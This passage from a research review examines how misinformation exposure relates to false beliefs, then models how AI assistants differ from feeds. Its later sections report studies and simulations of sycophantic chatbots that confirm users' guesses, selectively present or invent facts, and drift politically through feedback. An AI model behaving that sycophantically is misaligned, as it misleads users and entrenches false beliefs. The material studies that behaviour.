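Hostility to women did predict viewing. Many of the participants had answered questions about it in 2018, two years before their viewing was recorded. Other things being equal, the statistical model predicts 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week for someone with the lowest hostility score and 383 minutes for someone with the highest. The hostility came before the recorded viewing, as one would expect on the marker reading. But YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and Chen and colleagues allow that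 the people most open to persuasion may have been radicalised before then. Videos that someone watched in 2017 could have contributed to their hostility in 2018.

Other research sounds more alarming. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) counted seven studies of pathways to extremist videos, six of which implicated the recommendation system. The disagreement is partly over what counts as evidence. One of the six found that a user could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. This proves that the path exists but doesn't show how many people take it. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) sent simulated users down long trails of recommendations and found that the average slant of the recommendations hardly changed. For the most right-wing accounts,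 it rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in Google Search. Their paper, *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, compared the results Google showed people with the ones they clicked and with everything else they opened. According to Northeastern University, the published results cover 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020. An earlier version with slightly larger samples, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), scores each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. In 2020 the average gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats widened as people had more freedom to choose, from 0.037 in the results they saw to 0.096 in the results they clicked and 0.134 in all the news they opened.

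Differences in users' search terms and demographics largely explained even the small gap in what Google showed them, so the users partly created that gap themselves. In the extreme case, a person searches for an unreliable site by name to get to it. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* (2024) finds that search engines mostly lead people to unreliable sites after searches of this kind. In its main sample, the probability of ending up on an unreliable site was 0.93 after such a search and 0.003 after any other.

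### The repeat consumers

Nearly every study of this kind finds that a few people account for most of the consumption. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023) reports that 1% of Twitter users received 70% of exposures to Russian propaganda accounts during the 2016 election. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues found a similar concentration in Americans' reading about election fraud around the 2020 vote, in the working paper *Inattention and Differential Exposure*. The table compares these figures with some for more reputable material.

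| Source | Material | Share of people | Share of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* | Posts from Russian influence accounts, 2016 | 1% | 70% |
| Chen and colleagues | Views of extremist YouTube channels, 2020 | 1.1% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Views of alternative YouTube channels, 2020 | 1.9% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Views of mainstream news channels on YouTube, 2020 | 3.8% | 80% |
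| Lavigne and colleagues | Articles that left fraud claims unquestioned, 2020 | 1% | 39% |
| Lavigne and colleagues | Fact-checks of fraud claims, 2020 | 1% | 64% |
| Robertson and colleagues | Unreliable news in all browsing, 2020 | 11.9% | 90% |

A small minority also accounts for most viewing of mainstream news on YouTube, so concentrated audiences are not unique to bad information. Views of fact-checks were even more concentrated than views of articles that left fraud claims unchallenged. Most people read little about politics, and those who read a lot about it read a lot of every kind of political coverage.

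Repeat consumers also read ordinary news. In the 2016 data, 80% of the Trump supporters who read the most hard news visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 31% of those who read the least. Of the people who visited untrustworthy sites, 42% also opened a fact-checking site at some point, compared with 12% of everyone else. But of the 111 people Guess and colleagues identified as having read an article that a fact-checker had debunked, only three had read the debunking.

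The typical repeat consumer in these records is an older, conservative American with a strong interest in politics, who subscribes to favourite channels and goes straight to favourite sites. Moore and colleagues found that people who knew more about politics were more likely to visit untrustworthy sites. This profile does not fit a naive person misled by a feed. A survey of a thousand people may include only ten or twenty of these repeat consumers, although they are the people who matter most.

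### What believers had actually read

Lavigne and colleagues came closest to linking browsing records to belief in a false claim. They used a language model to classify whether each article about election fraud that their participants opened questioned the claim that fraud was widespread. This avoids judging an article by its publisher's reputation, which turned out to be a rough guide to the article's content. Even on untrustworthy sites, 58% of the articles about fraud participants opened in the 2020 period questioned the claim at some point.

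When Biden supporters read about fraud on untrustworthy sites, 84% of their page views were of articles that questioned the fraud claims, compared with 50% for Trump supporters. Two people could therefore visit the same sites and still read quite different claims. Source diet, as most studies measure it, doesn't capture which articles people choose within a site.

The participants also said whether they thought Biden had rightfully won. Of those who accepted the result, 48% had opened at least one article questioning the fraud claims, compared with 41% of those who rejected it. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is too small to help much in predicting what someone believed. More than half of Trump supporters had opened nothing about fraud. Their beliefs must have come mostly from sources the browser extension could not record, such as television, posts in a social media feed,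 friends, or Trump's speeches.

Days after a gunman tried to kill Trump in 2024, researchers asked Americans where they had heard conspiracy theories about the attack and which ones they believed. *Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* (2025) found that people most often reported encountering the theories on social media, but getting information there was not consistently linked to accepting them. Getting information from people they knew was more closely linked to acceptance. The survey cannot show whether friends persuade one another or people with similar suspicions become friends.

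### Asking the same people twice

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once, so they can at least tell whether media use or belief came first, which they can't do with a one-off survey.

Romer and Jamieson (2021), in *Patterns of Media Use, Strength of Belief in COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories*, questioned 840 Americans in March 2020 and again in July. They asked about three claims: that drug companies had created the coronavirus, that China had made it as a weapon, and that officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, were exaggerating the danger to hurt Trump. In outline, their model is

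**belief in July = a × belief in March + b × media use in March + controls**

The coefficient *b* shows whether people who used a kind of media in March later believed more or less than their earlier answers would suggest. With every variable on a common scale, *b* was about 0.16 for conservative media such as Fox News, 0.07 for social media and −0.09 for mainstream newspapers. The controls included education and political ideology.

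The July beliefs cannot have caused the March media use, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but two other explanations remain possible.

One possible confounder is a lasting characteristic that both draws people to certain media and makes their beliefs grow. For example, two people may have the same belief score in March, but one distrusts officials far more and has accepted more new rumours by July. If she also watches more conservative television, her increase in belief would be wrongly attributed to television in the model. Romer and Jamieson acknowledge that a characteristic they did not control for could have driven the changes, and they did not measure conspiracy mentality in this study.

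The other is plain measurement error, and it may be larger than it sounds. Three questions capture a belief imperfectly, so controlling for the March score removes only part of the belief people already held. Media use then picks up some of what is left. With a single kind of media and no other controls, the coefficient is

**b = (r₂ₘ − r₁₂ × r₁ₘ) / (1 − r₁ₘ²)**

where r₁ₘ is the correlation of media use with the March belief score, r₂ₘ its correlation with the July score, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two scores. Suppose that nobody's true belief changed and that conservative media had no effect at all. Romer and Jamieson report r₁ₘ as 0.37 and the reliability of the scores as 0.71 and 0.74. The two scores would then correlate at √(0.71 × 0.74), or about 0.725, and r₂ₘ would be about 0.378. Putting these into the formula gives a *b* of 0.13, from no effect whatever. The same sum gives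 0.05 for social media and −0.09 for newspapers, close to the published values.

The calculation is rough and probably exaggerates the problem. It leaves out the controls, and the reliability figures treat a person's settled opinion of, say, drug companies as noise. But it shows that coefficients of this size are weak evidence of influence even when their confidence intervals exclude zero.

In this panel, beliefs changed during those months. Belief in the CDC claim rose from 34% to 61% among people who relied on conservative media, while among readers of mainstream newspapers it went from 13% to 12%. It rose almost as much, from 40% to 63%, among people who called themselves conservative. Trump was making similar accusations at the time, and his supporters could hear them outside conservative media. Repeated polls in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (2022), which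 asked different questions about similar claims, found no rise. The share of Americans who thought political groups were exaggerating the virus to damage Trump was 29% in March 2020 and 28% in June. Differences in wording may explain the conflicting results, or the panel may have been unusual.

### Conspiracy mentality as a common cause

Romer and Jamieson soon tested the obvious candidate for a lasting characteristic, a tendency to believe conspiracy theories. *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) reports on another panel, which they surveyed in 2019 and again in early 2021. People who in 2019 believed older conspiracy theories, for example that fluoride in tap water is a way of dumping industrial waste, were more likely in 2021 both to use conservative media and to believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and less likely to read mainstream newspapers.

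The model splits the link between the 2019 mindset and the 2021 beliefs into a direct part of 0.56 and a part of 0.20, about a quarter of the total, that runs through media use. Avoiding newspapers accounts for 0.089 of the media part, and using Fox News and its more extreme rivals accounts for 0.085 combined, so avoiding newspapers seems to matter at least as much as using those outlets. Social media use has no direct relation to the COVID-19 beliefs once the model includes political ideology and other media.

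This is better evidence for a common cause than anything in the Facebook records, because of the timing. The researchers measured the older beliefs in 2019, before anyone could have heard the claim that the CDC was exaggerating COVID-19 deaths, so that claim could not have caused them. But the 2019 questions named particular theories, so they did not strictly measure conspiracy mentality. The researchers also measured media use and COVID-19 beliefs in the same 2021 survey, so the quarter of the association attributed to media use could partly reflect the effect of COVID-19 beliefs on media use.

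What people watch may also affect the conspiratorial mindset. Use of conservative media had almost no correlation with conspiratorial thinking in 2019 (0.03) but a noticeable one in 2021 (0.23). Romer and Jamieson think media that support the mindset can strengthen it, though some of the change may come from their using different questions in the two years. The result fits with Enders and colleagues' finding that social media use was associated with conspiracy beliefs only among people already inclined to them. People's disposition can lead them to a source that also influences them.

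A conspiracy mindset does not always lead people to sources that reinforce it. In *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination* (2023), Americans with this mindset were also more likely to follow Black Entertainment Television (BET) and other media aimed at non-white audiences, and using those media was associated with less belief in pandemic conspiracies.

### Changing what people see

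In an experiment, unlike in a panel survey, chance decides who gets which information. By far the largest experiment on this question took place on Facebook during the 2020 American election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 23,377 consenting users to two groups. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics lower in one group's feeds and left the other group's feeds unchanged.

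Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for untreated users. The treatment did not measurably change users' belief in false claims, polarisation or political views. For seven of the eight main outcomes, the estimated effect was negligible, at no more than 0.03 standard deviations. None of the 272 comparisons among subgroups showed a reliable effect.

Treated users also worked against the change. When they did see a like-minded post, they were more likely than untreated users to react to it, comment on it or share it. Seeing fewer of these posts does not seem to have reduced their interest in them.

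This is strong evidence that a moderately less one-sided feed does not change minds in three months, but weaker evidence about unsubstantiated sources, because like-minded sources are mostly friends and family posting about other things. The treatment reduced posts from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly spreading misinformation, but only from about 2.0 a day to 1.4. The average user saw too few of these posts for a cut to have made much difference.

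Averages are a particular problem when exposure is so concentrated. Suppose that 2% of the participants were heavy consumers of misinformation, and that the treatment reduced their false beliefs by half a standard deviation, a large effect. If nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, too little to detect even in an experiment this large. Nyhan and colleagues compared users by ideology, digital literacy and how much like-minded content they usually saw, but the comparisons they list do not include conspiracy mentality or earlier exposure to misinformation. They also point out that most of their participants had already used Facebook for years, and that adding like-minded content might have a larger effect than removing it, which they chose not to test for ethical reasons.

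More recent experiments have slanted recommendations towards views a person already favours. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) did this with YouTube videos and found limited effects on policy opinions. But a person can keep the same view of a policy while coming to believe a new false claim that supports it.

Effects are easier to find when researchers test particular claims instead of changing the mix of content people see. It is well established, for example, that repetition raises belief. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (2018), Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand showed people false headlines and later asked them to rate the accuracy of a longer list. People rated the headlines they had already seen as somewhat more accurate, even a week later and even when the headline went against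 their politics. Repetition did not increase belief in plainly absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

This offers a mechanism by which exposure could lead to belief, even in people who are not especially gullible. A person who reads the same sites every day will meet the same claims repeatedly, and each may come to feel a little truer. However, the gain from one repetition is small, and laboratory experiments cannot show what happens after hundreds. The effect also concerns the repeated claim, whereas the original Facebook argument was about credulity in general. Becoming used to the idea that vaccines contain microchips need not make anyone readier to believe in chemtrails.

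The other main evidence that content can do harm comes from research on vaccination. Romer and Jamieson cite an experiment in which reading vaccine conspiracy theories made people more hesitant to vaccinate. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used experiments to measure how much different headlines lowered people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They then multiplied the predicted effects by the number of times Facebook users in the United States had seen each story in early 2021.

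Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were persuasive but rare, and by this estimate they reduced vaccination intentions by about 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines reduced them by about 2.3 points, roughly 46 times as much. One of the most widely seen of these stories, carried by the *Chicago Tribune*, was about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The story was accurate, but its headline suggested a conclusion that the facts did not support.

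The estimate assumes that a headline has the same effect in a feed as in a survey, and it covers intentions rather than beliefs or actual injections. Even so, it shows a problem with any measure of exposure based on sources. Much of the estimated damage came from a mainstream newspaper that would never appear on a list of unsubstantiated sources. A person whose sources all met the standards of Guess and colleagues could still have seen the most harmful stories.

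These results are compatible with the null result on Facebook. Seeing a specific claim, especially more than once, can change what a person thinks about that claim. A moderate change in the overall mix of a feed alters very few such encounters and leaves most people's opinions unchanged. Guess, Lockett and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion in "'Fake news' may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims". The limited effects may reassure anyone worried about election results, but the increase in false beliefs is the subject of this report.

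### Which reading the evidence favours

The trait reading fits the evidence best, if the trait includes political loyalty as well as conspiracy mentality. Suspicion of fluoride and the government in 2019 predicted belief in conspiracy theories about a disease that did not yet exist, and media use accounted for less than half of that link. The marker reading, in which people choose sources that match beliefs they already hold, explains the browsing records well, since those records include subscribers and people who searched for unreliable sites by name. It explains belief in new claims less well, because nobody can choose a source to match a belief they have not yet formed. In practice the two readings overlap a great deal, since belief in three old conspiracy theories is both a belief and a sign of a disposition.

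Exposure plays a smaller part, by making people more likely to believe the particular claims they see. The evidence does not show that regularly consuming unsubstantiated sources makes people more gullible in general. This remains possible for the 1 or 2% of people who consume most of the material, because no study reviewed here followed such people from before their first visits, and the one large field experiment could have missed a substantial effect on them.

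## Models of how a conversation differs from a feed

Everything people saw in the Facebook, YouTube and Google studies existed before they came across it, whereas an assistant writes its answer after it receives the question. Several researchers have tried to work out how this difference could affect people's beliefs, mostly with equations and simulations, and in one case with a philosophical argument. Such models cannot show what happens to real users, but they show what would have to be true for the Facebook pattern to carry over to assistants.

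### What changes, and what each change predicts

The most important change from a feed to a chat assistant is in how much a person's choice of source affects the claims they see. Someone who follows a chemtrail page gets more chemtrail posts, whereas a general assistant such as ChatGPT usually gives everyone the mainstream account of a disputed subject. If nothing else were different, followers of conspiracy pages and other people would encounter false claims about equally often when using an assistant, and could differ only in how often they believed them.

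Source diet could still affect what people encounter in a conversation, through what they ask rather than whom they follow. According to *@GrokSet* (2026), X users who call on Grok in public threads rarely ask neutral questions about facts and often want it to settle a political argument. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite similar research on search engines, where people type "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects" and don't notice the slant. Someone who has spent years on vaccine pages knows which ingredients and whistleblowers to ask about. If so, the effect of source diet should appear when people write their own questions and vanish when researchers give everyone the same one.

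Feeds and search engines are also limited to what somebody has published. In 2016, untrustworthy liberal articles seem to have been scarce, which limited how many false claims that suited their views Clinton supporters could find. An assistant that goes along with its user can write new arguments, even for a belief that nobody else holds. Causes with the most publishers should then no longer have an advantage in the supply of supporting material. Some of the resulting false beliefs would be too individual to show up in a survey that lists well-known conspiracy theories.

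A post in a feed comes with a publisher's name, a count of likes and other people's comments. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of research on chatbot design, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) object that the usual chatbot instead offers one authoritative voice and a finished answer. Without a feed's cues, people who distrust newspapers may accept a fact they would have rejected under a newspaper's name, and people who would scroll past a conspiracy page may accept a false claim that the assistant took from one. Both changes would bring the two groups' acceptance rates closer together, the second by misleading people who usually choose reliable sources. This prediction fails if people come to see the assistant as a partisan outlet.

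An assistant can also answer objections. Few conspiracy users on Facebook had any recorded contact with debunking posts, but anyone who asks an assistant about a rumour may get a correction and can dispute it. People who read a lot of conspiracy material have more objections to raise. If the assistant answers those objections well, these readers should receive the most correction, and the gap between their beliefs and other users' should shrink as the conversation goes on. If it gives in when users keep objecting, it will agree more with these readers because they persist longer.

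When a shared assistant has memory, its answers to different people become less alike, because the sources each person usually reads can influence new answers. Even one sentence about the user can change the answers. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models that had mostly matched Democrats' survey answers mostly matched Republicans' once the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. Differences between users should therefore be small on new accounts and grow as the assistant stores more about each person.

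Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, describe the overall result as two-way amplification, in which the user shapes the answers turn by turn and the answers shape what the user believes. They contrast this with the largely one-way relationship between a person and a feed. The difference is one of degree, since a like on Facebook also affects what appears next. But a message can convey more than a like, because the user can state the whole belief and ask for reasons to hold it.

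### An agreeable assistant and a perfectly rational user

Suppose that a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a local factory is hiding a chemical leak. She asks an assistant about it in five different ways, and each time the answer is that the signs point to a leak. She treats every answer as fresh evidence that doubles the odds. Her odds start at 1 to 4, and after five doublings they are

**(1/4) × 2⁵ = 8**

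or 8 to 1, which is a belief of about 89%.

Now suppose she reads the same five answers but knows that the assistant confirms whatever people suggest. It would have given those answers even if there were no leak, so each one multiplies her odds by 1 and her belief stays at 20%.

Suspecting that some of the assistant's answers are automatic agreement protects her only partly. If an honest assistant would confirm a real leak 80% of the time and an imaginary one 40% of the time, each confirmation she knows to be honest doubles her odds. If she thinks that half the answers are honest and half are automatic, each confirmation multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Five confirmations then raise her estimate from 20% to 47%, even if all five were automatic and so gave her no evidence of a leak.

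Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a simulation on this kind of reasoning. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to settle a single yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and in the simulation the true answer is yes. Each round of conversation has four steps:

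1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 30% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30% of rounds.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
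4. The user updates her belief.

The user starts undecided, at 50%, and believes the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic delusional spiral" whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate above the baseline. A comparison chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled people, but less often at every level. Agreement therefore did harm beyond that of the false facts themselves. When a few early facts happen to support the false answer, the user becomes a little more likely to voice it, and the chatbot then gives her more facts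 that support it. This happens even though the chatbot in the model does not aim to persuade anyone.

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. When Chandra and colleagues did this, spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy, because the chatbot could choose which true fact to mention. Their settings show how the selection works. An impartial chatbot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. If the user has just voiced the false opinion, a truthful sycophant can find a misleading fact whenever at least one of its two facts is misleading, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If she has voiced the true opinion, it reports a misleading fact only when both are misleading, with a probability of 0.4², or 16%. For a user whose belief in the false answer is *b*, the share of misleading facts is

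**0.64b + 0.16(1 − b) = 0.16 + 0.48b**

This passes one half when *b* is about 0.71. A user who is more than 71% sure of the falsehood will hear mostly true facts that support it and will tend to become more sure, while a user below that level will tend to recover. A user whose belief is under 50% would hear fewer misleading facts than from an impartial chatbot.

If years of reading vaccine pages have left one person 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous and her neighbour 20% sure, the same truthful, agreeable assistant would tend to push them further apart, even though neither chose it for its views. The Facebook pattern would then largely persist, as the marker reading describes. People's old source diets would still predict which claims they accept, because those diets reflect what each person believed before using the assistant. The extended model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*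 (2026) also has a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's prior view.

Chandra and colleagues next considered a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic. She doesn't know how sycophantic this one is, so she tries to infer that along with the answer to her question. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than at baseline when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, she noticed the sycophancy and discounted it. A truthful sycophant misled her more often than one that invented facts, apparently because selective truth is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics: a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate by presenting evidence strategically, even if the judge knows the strategy.

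The paper's title makes the danger to a rational person sound greater than it is. The rate of one in two applies to a user who reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that the chatbot is impartial. By probability theory, a user who starts undecided and correctly understands how evidence reaches her has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. That limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy she thought possible, so the rate at a particular level can be higher. Chandra and colleagues accept that some of the remaining increases are small, but argue that a small rate still matters when a billion people use these systems.

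Some other assumptions also make spirals easier. One is that 50% to 70% is a realistic level of sycophancy, based on a test of leading AI models. But Batista and Griffiths report that the AI models in that test gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Another is that the simulated user hears from nobody else for 100 rounds. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) finds that all the existing models leave out other sources in this way. A real user has friends, newspapers and other websites, though these may not help someone who gets much of their information from conspiracy sources.

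One assumption has the opposite effect. The simulated user voices the false opinion only as often as she believes it, whereas a real sceptic may raise a rumour repeatedly to check it. Like the woman with the factory, a sceptic who asked five times would get five confirmations of something she thought unlikely if the assistant took each question for an opinion.

The level of sycophancy can also change. *Teacher Knows It Best* describes a version of the model, by a researcher named Gallacher, in which the chatbot adjusts its sycophancy to the user's satisfaction, and this speeds up the spiral. Commercial pressure can work similarly. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after users objected to its less flattering manner in August 2025.

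Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, give a reason to expect less damage. In their model, people who are used to slanted advice correct for the slant and still use the information. Agreement misleads them only if it goes beyond the usual level or if they don't expect it. This would explain why, in their experiment, a sycophantic assistant brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together. The assistant has to pass on some unwelcome information for this to work, because a user who correctly discounts an assistant that always agrees isn't misled but learns nothing from it.

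There is some evidence that the loop exists outside simulations. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted statistical models to the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the person was the main influence. But everyone studied had shown such thinking, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users would develop it.

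### Agreement as biased sampling

Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a sampling problem. In their model, a sycophantic assistant draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user were right, rather than from the world as it is, as an honest assistant would. The user takes these examples for ordinary evidence and grows more confident, although they only reflect her own hypothesis.

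They prove that a group of such users learns nothing on average. If *d₀* is what the users know at the start, *d₁* is the example that the assistant supplies and *h* is any hypothesis, then

**average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)**

The average is over users who propose hypotheses in proportion to how probable they find them. Suppose 100 people all think there is a 20% chance of a leak, so about 20 suggest to the assistant that there is a leak and 80 suggest that there is none. If the assistant keeps giving each person examples that fit their suggestion, about 20 will become convinced that there is a leak and 80 that there is none. The average belief is still 20%, even though everyone is now sure.

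In Batista and Griffiths' model, an assistant makes people more certain of what they already lean towards, so the differences between groups persist. If 30% of conspiracy followers and 10% of other people lean towards a claim, roughly the same shares will become convinced of it. The sycophantic assistant in Chandra and colleagues' model can widen this gap because it picks the most flattering reply available, whereas Batista and Griffiths' picks a typical one. Nobody has established which model is closer to the behaviour of real assistants.

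Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 online participants with a version of Wason's number task. Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An assistant running on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants were split into groups, and the assistant chose its sequences differently for each group.

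| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random, from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| As GPT-5.1 does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

In a fifth group, the assistant was told to praise participants but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. Participants with the default assistant did about as badly as those whose assistant was told to confirm every guess. All the sequences in the table's first three groups fitted the true rule, so participants could become surer of a wrong answer without receiving a false example. Chandra and colleagues' truthful sycophant does something similar in simulation.

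The fivefold difference between random sequences and the default assistant comes from an exploratory comparison. The planned comparison, between the default assistant and the one that contradicted guesses, only just reached statistical significance. The default assistant's effect on confidence was also small. About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, against 2% of the group whose guesses the assistant confirmed, so the estimate of the large fall in confidence may be somewhat inaccurate. Contradiction probably helped less than random sequences because it can suggest another narrow rule. For example, 2-8-14 disproves "goes up by two" but fits "goes up in equal steps".

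Few people care about a rule for even numbers, and nobody comes to the task with a history of reading about one, so it is a poor guide to how someone would treat a claim about vaccines, as Batista and Griffiths admit. The task does show that people can become more confident in a wrong idea without a history of reading bad sources, which would weaken the link between the sources people read and the false claims they believe. Batista and Griffiths also suggest that the default assistant may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples that fit it. If so, part of the problem is ordinary helpfulness, and a user could avoid it by asking for a counterexample.

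### Holding a false belief together with an assistant

In these models, the user holds the belief and the assistant only supplies evidence. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; final version 2026), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that this division is too simple. She starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person and the things or people they rely on. In a standard example, a man with Alzheimer's disease looks up a museum's address in a notebook that he uses in place of his memory. A married couple may likewise reconstruct a holiday together, each adding details. They can also settle on a false memory and become surer of it than either would have been alone.

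Osler thinks that an assistant is both a tool for storing and working out ideas, like the notebook, and something that replies like a partner who shares the user's world. People normally check their sense of reality against others, such as by asking whether anyone else can hear a ringing noise. An assistant seems to offer this check while taking the user's own account as its starting point. In her example, Osler asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer, whereas a friend might have asked whether the inheritance existed.

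On Facebook, a person with an unusual suspicion had to find a page or group that shared it, and this showed in their source diet. Osler writes that a person with an agreeable assistant doesn't need to find a fringe community. A user who thinks an election was stolen could work with the assistant on a theory of how it was done and who did it, and end up with a more coherent theory than they started with. If this were common, source diet would predict belief in false claims less well. Loneliness might predict it better, since Osler expects isolated people to find such an assistant especially attractive.

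The argument is most convincing for beliefs about a user's own life. An assistant cannot know what someone's mother owns, and Osler doubts that better fact-checking will solve this. But it has plenty of material on vaccines and elections, and a general assistant usually contradicts conspiracy theories about them. Her election example is hypothetical. Her main real case is a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021, but he was psychotic and was using a companion app that played his girlfriend. She also accepts that her practical worries do not depend on the philosophical theory. A survey would measure a false belief in the same way whether it is spread across a person and a machine or sits in the person's head.

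### Users who train their own assistants

The prediction that assistants will weaken the Facebook pattern depends heavily on people of all kinds getting similar answers. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, describe how those answers could diverge. If people with different politics choose different assistants, as an earlier experiment found Americans do to some extent, and each company trains its assistant on its own users' feedback, the assistants could move apart. The growing difference would attract still more one-sided audiences, making the choice of an assistant more like the choice of a page to follow.

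To test the training step, they made two copies of a language model and trained them on feedback simulated from American survey data. The simulated audience was 90% Democratic for one copy and 10% Democratic for the other. They then gave both copies 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely, and repeated the procedure five times with each of three models. The two copies chose different answers on 12.1% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average.

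Törnberg and colleagues chose the 90/10 split to make any effect visible, not to represent today's market. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The team also did not train two copies on the same mix of feedback, so chance differences in training account for an unknown part of the disagreement, although its consistent political direction is harder to explain by chance.

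Pooling the feedback nearly removed the effect. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the general population, and 3.8% when all of it did. The test used one small model and one run per level, so the exact figures mean little, but disagreement fell at each step.

A simulation then put choice and training together, with 5,000 users and four assistants that began almost alike. Positions run from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. After each round of choices, every assistant moves according to

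**new position = old position + η(audience average − old position) − λ(old position)**

where η is how strongly it responds to its own users and λ is how strongly its developer pulls it back to the centre. With the main settings of 0.05 and 0.01, an assistant whose audience stayed the same would settle five sixths of the way from the centre to its average user. Raising λ to 0.05 would leave it halfway. In the full simulation the audiences do not stay the same, and small initial differences grew into lasting ones. When Törnberg and colleagues shuffled the feedback so that assistants no longer learned from their own users, the growth largely disappeared. The main simulation also assumes that users care about political fit about as strongly as the earlier experiment could plausibly imply. With less sensitive users or stronger central control, the assistants need not separate.

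Personalisation could relieve some of this pressure, since an assistant that tells Democrats and Republicans different things leaves less demand for a rival. In an exploratory test, a version of Mistral trained on feedback from both parties gave different answers to self-described Democrats and Republicans on about a fifth of the questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. The two groups would then get different answers from the same product, which is harder to notice than if they used separate products.

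Several of these steps remain untested. Nobody has shown that people would notice the differences that feedback produced between the two copies and choose one because of them, though Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind experiment. Companies disclose little about how they use feedback, so it is unclear whether any of them trains an assistant mainly on feedback from its own politically distinct audience. The survey questions concern attitudes, and an assistant could move to the right on taxes without becoming more likely to say that an election was stolen. The simulated audiences differ only in party, and nobody has tried the same training with feedback from people who mostly read unsubstantiated sources.

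## Surveys and choice experiments on picking and questioning an assistant

In the simulations of diverging assistants, people pick an assistant partly for its politics, and in the simulations of sycophancy, they tell it what they already believe. Researchers have begun to test whether real people do these things, usually by comparing Democrats with Republicans and only occasionally by comparing people who do and don't believe in conspiracy theories.

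### Who uses which assistant

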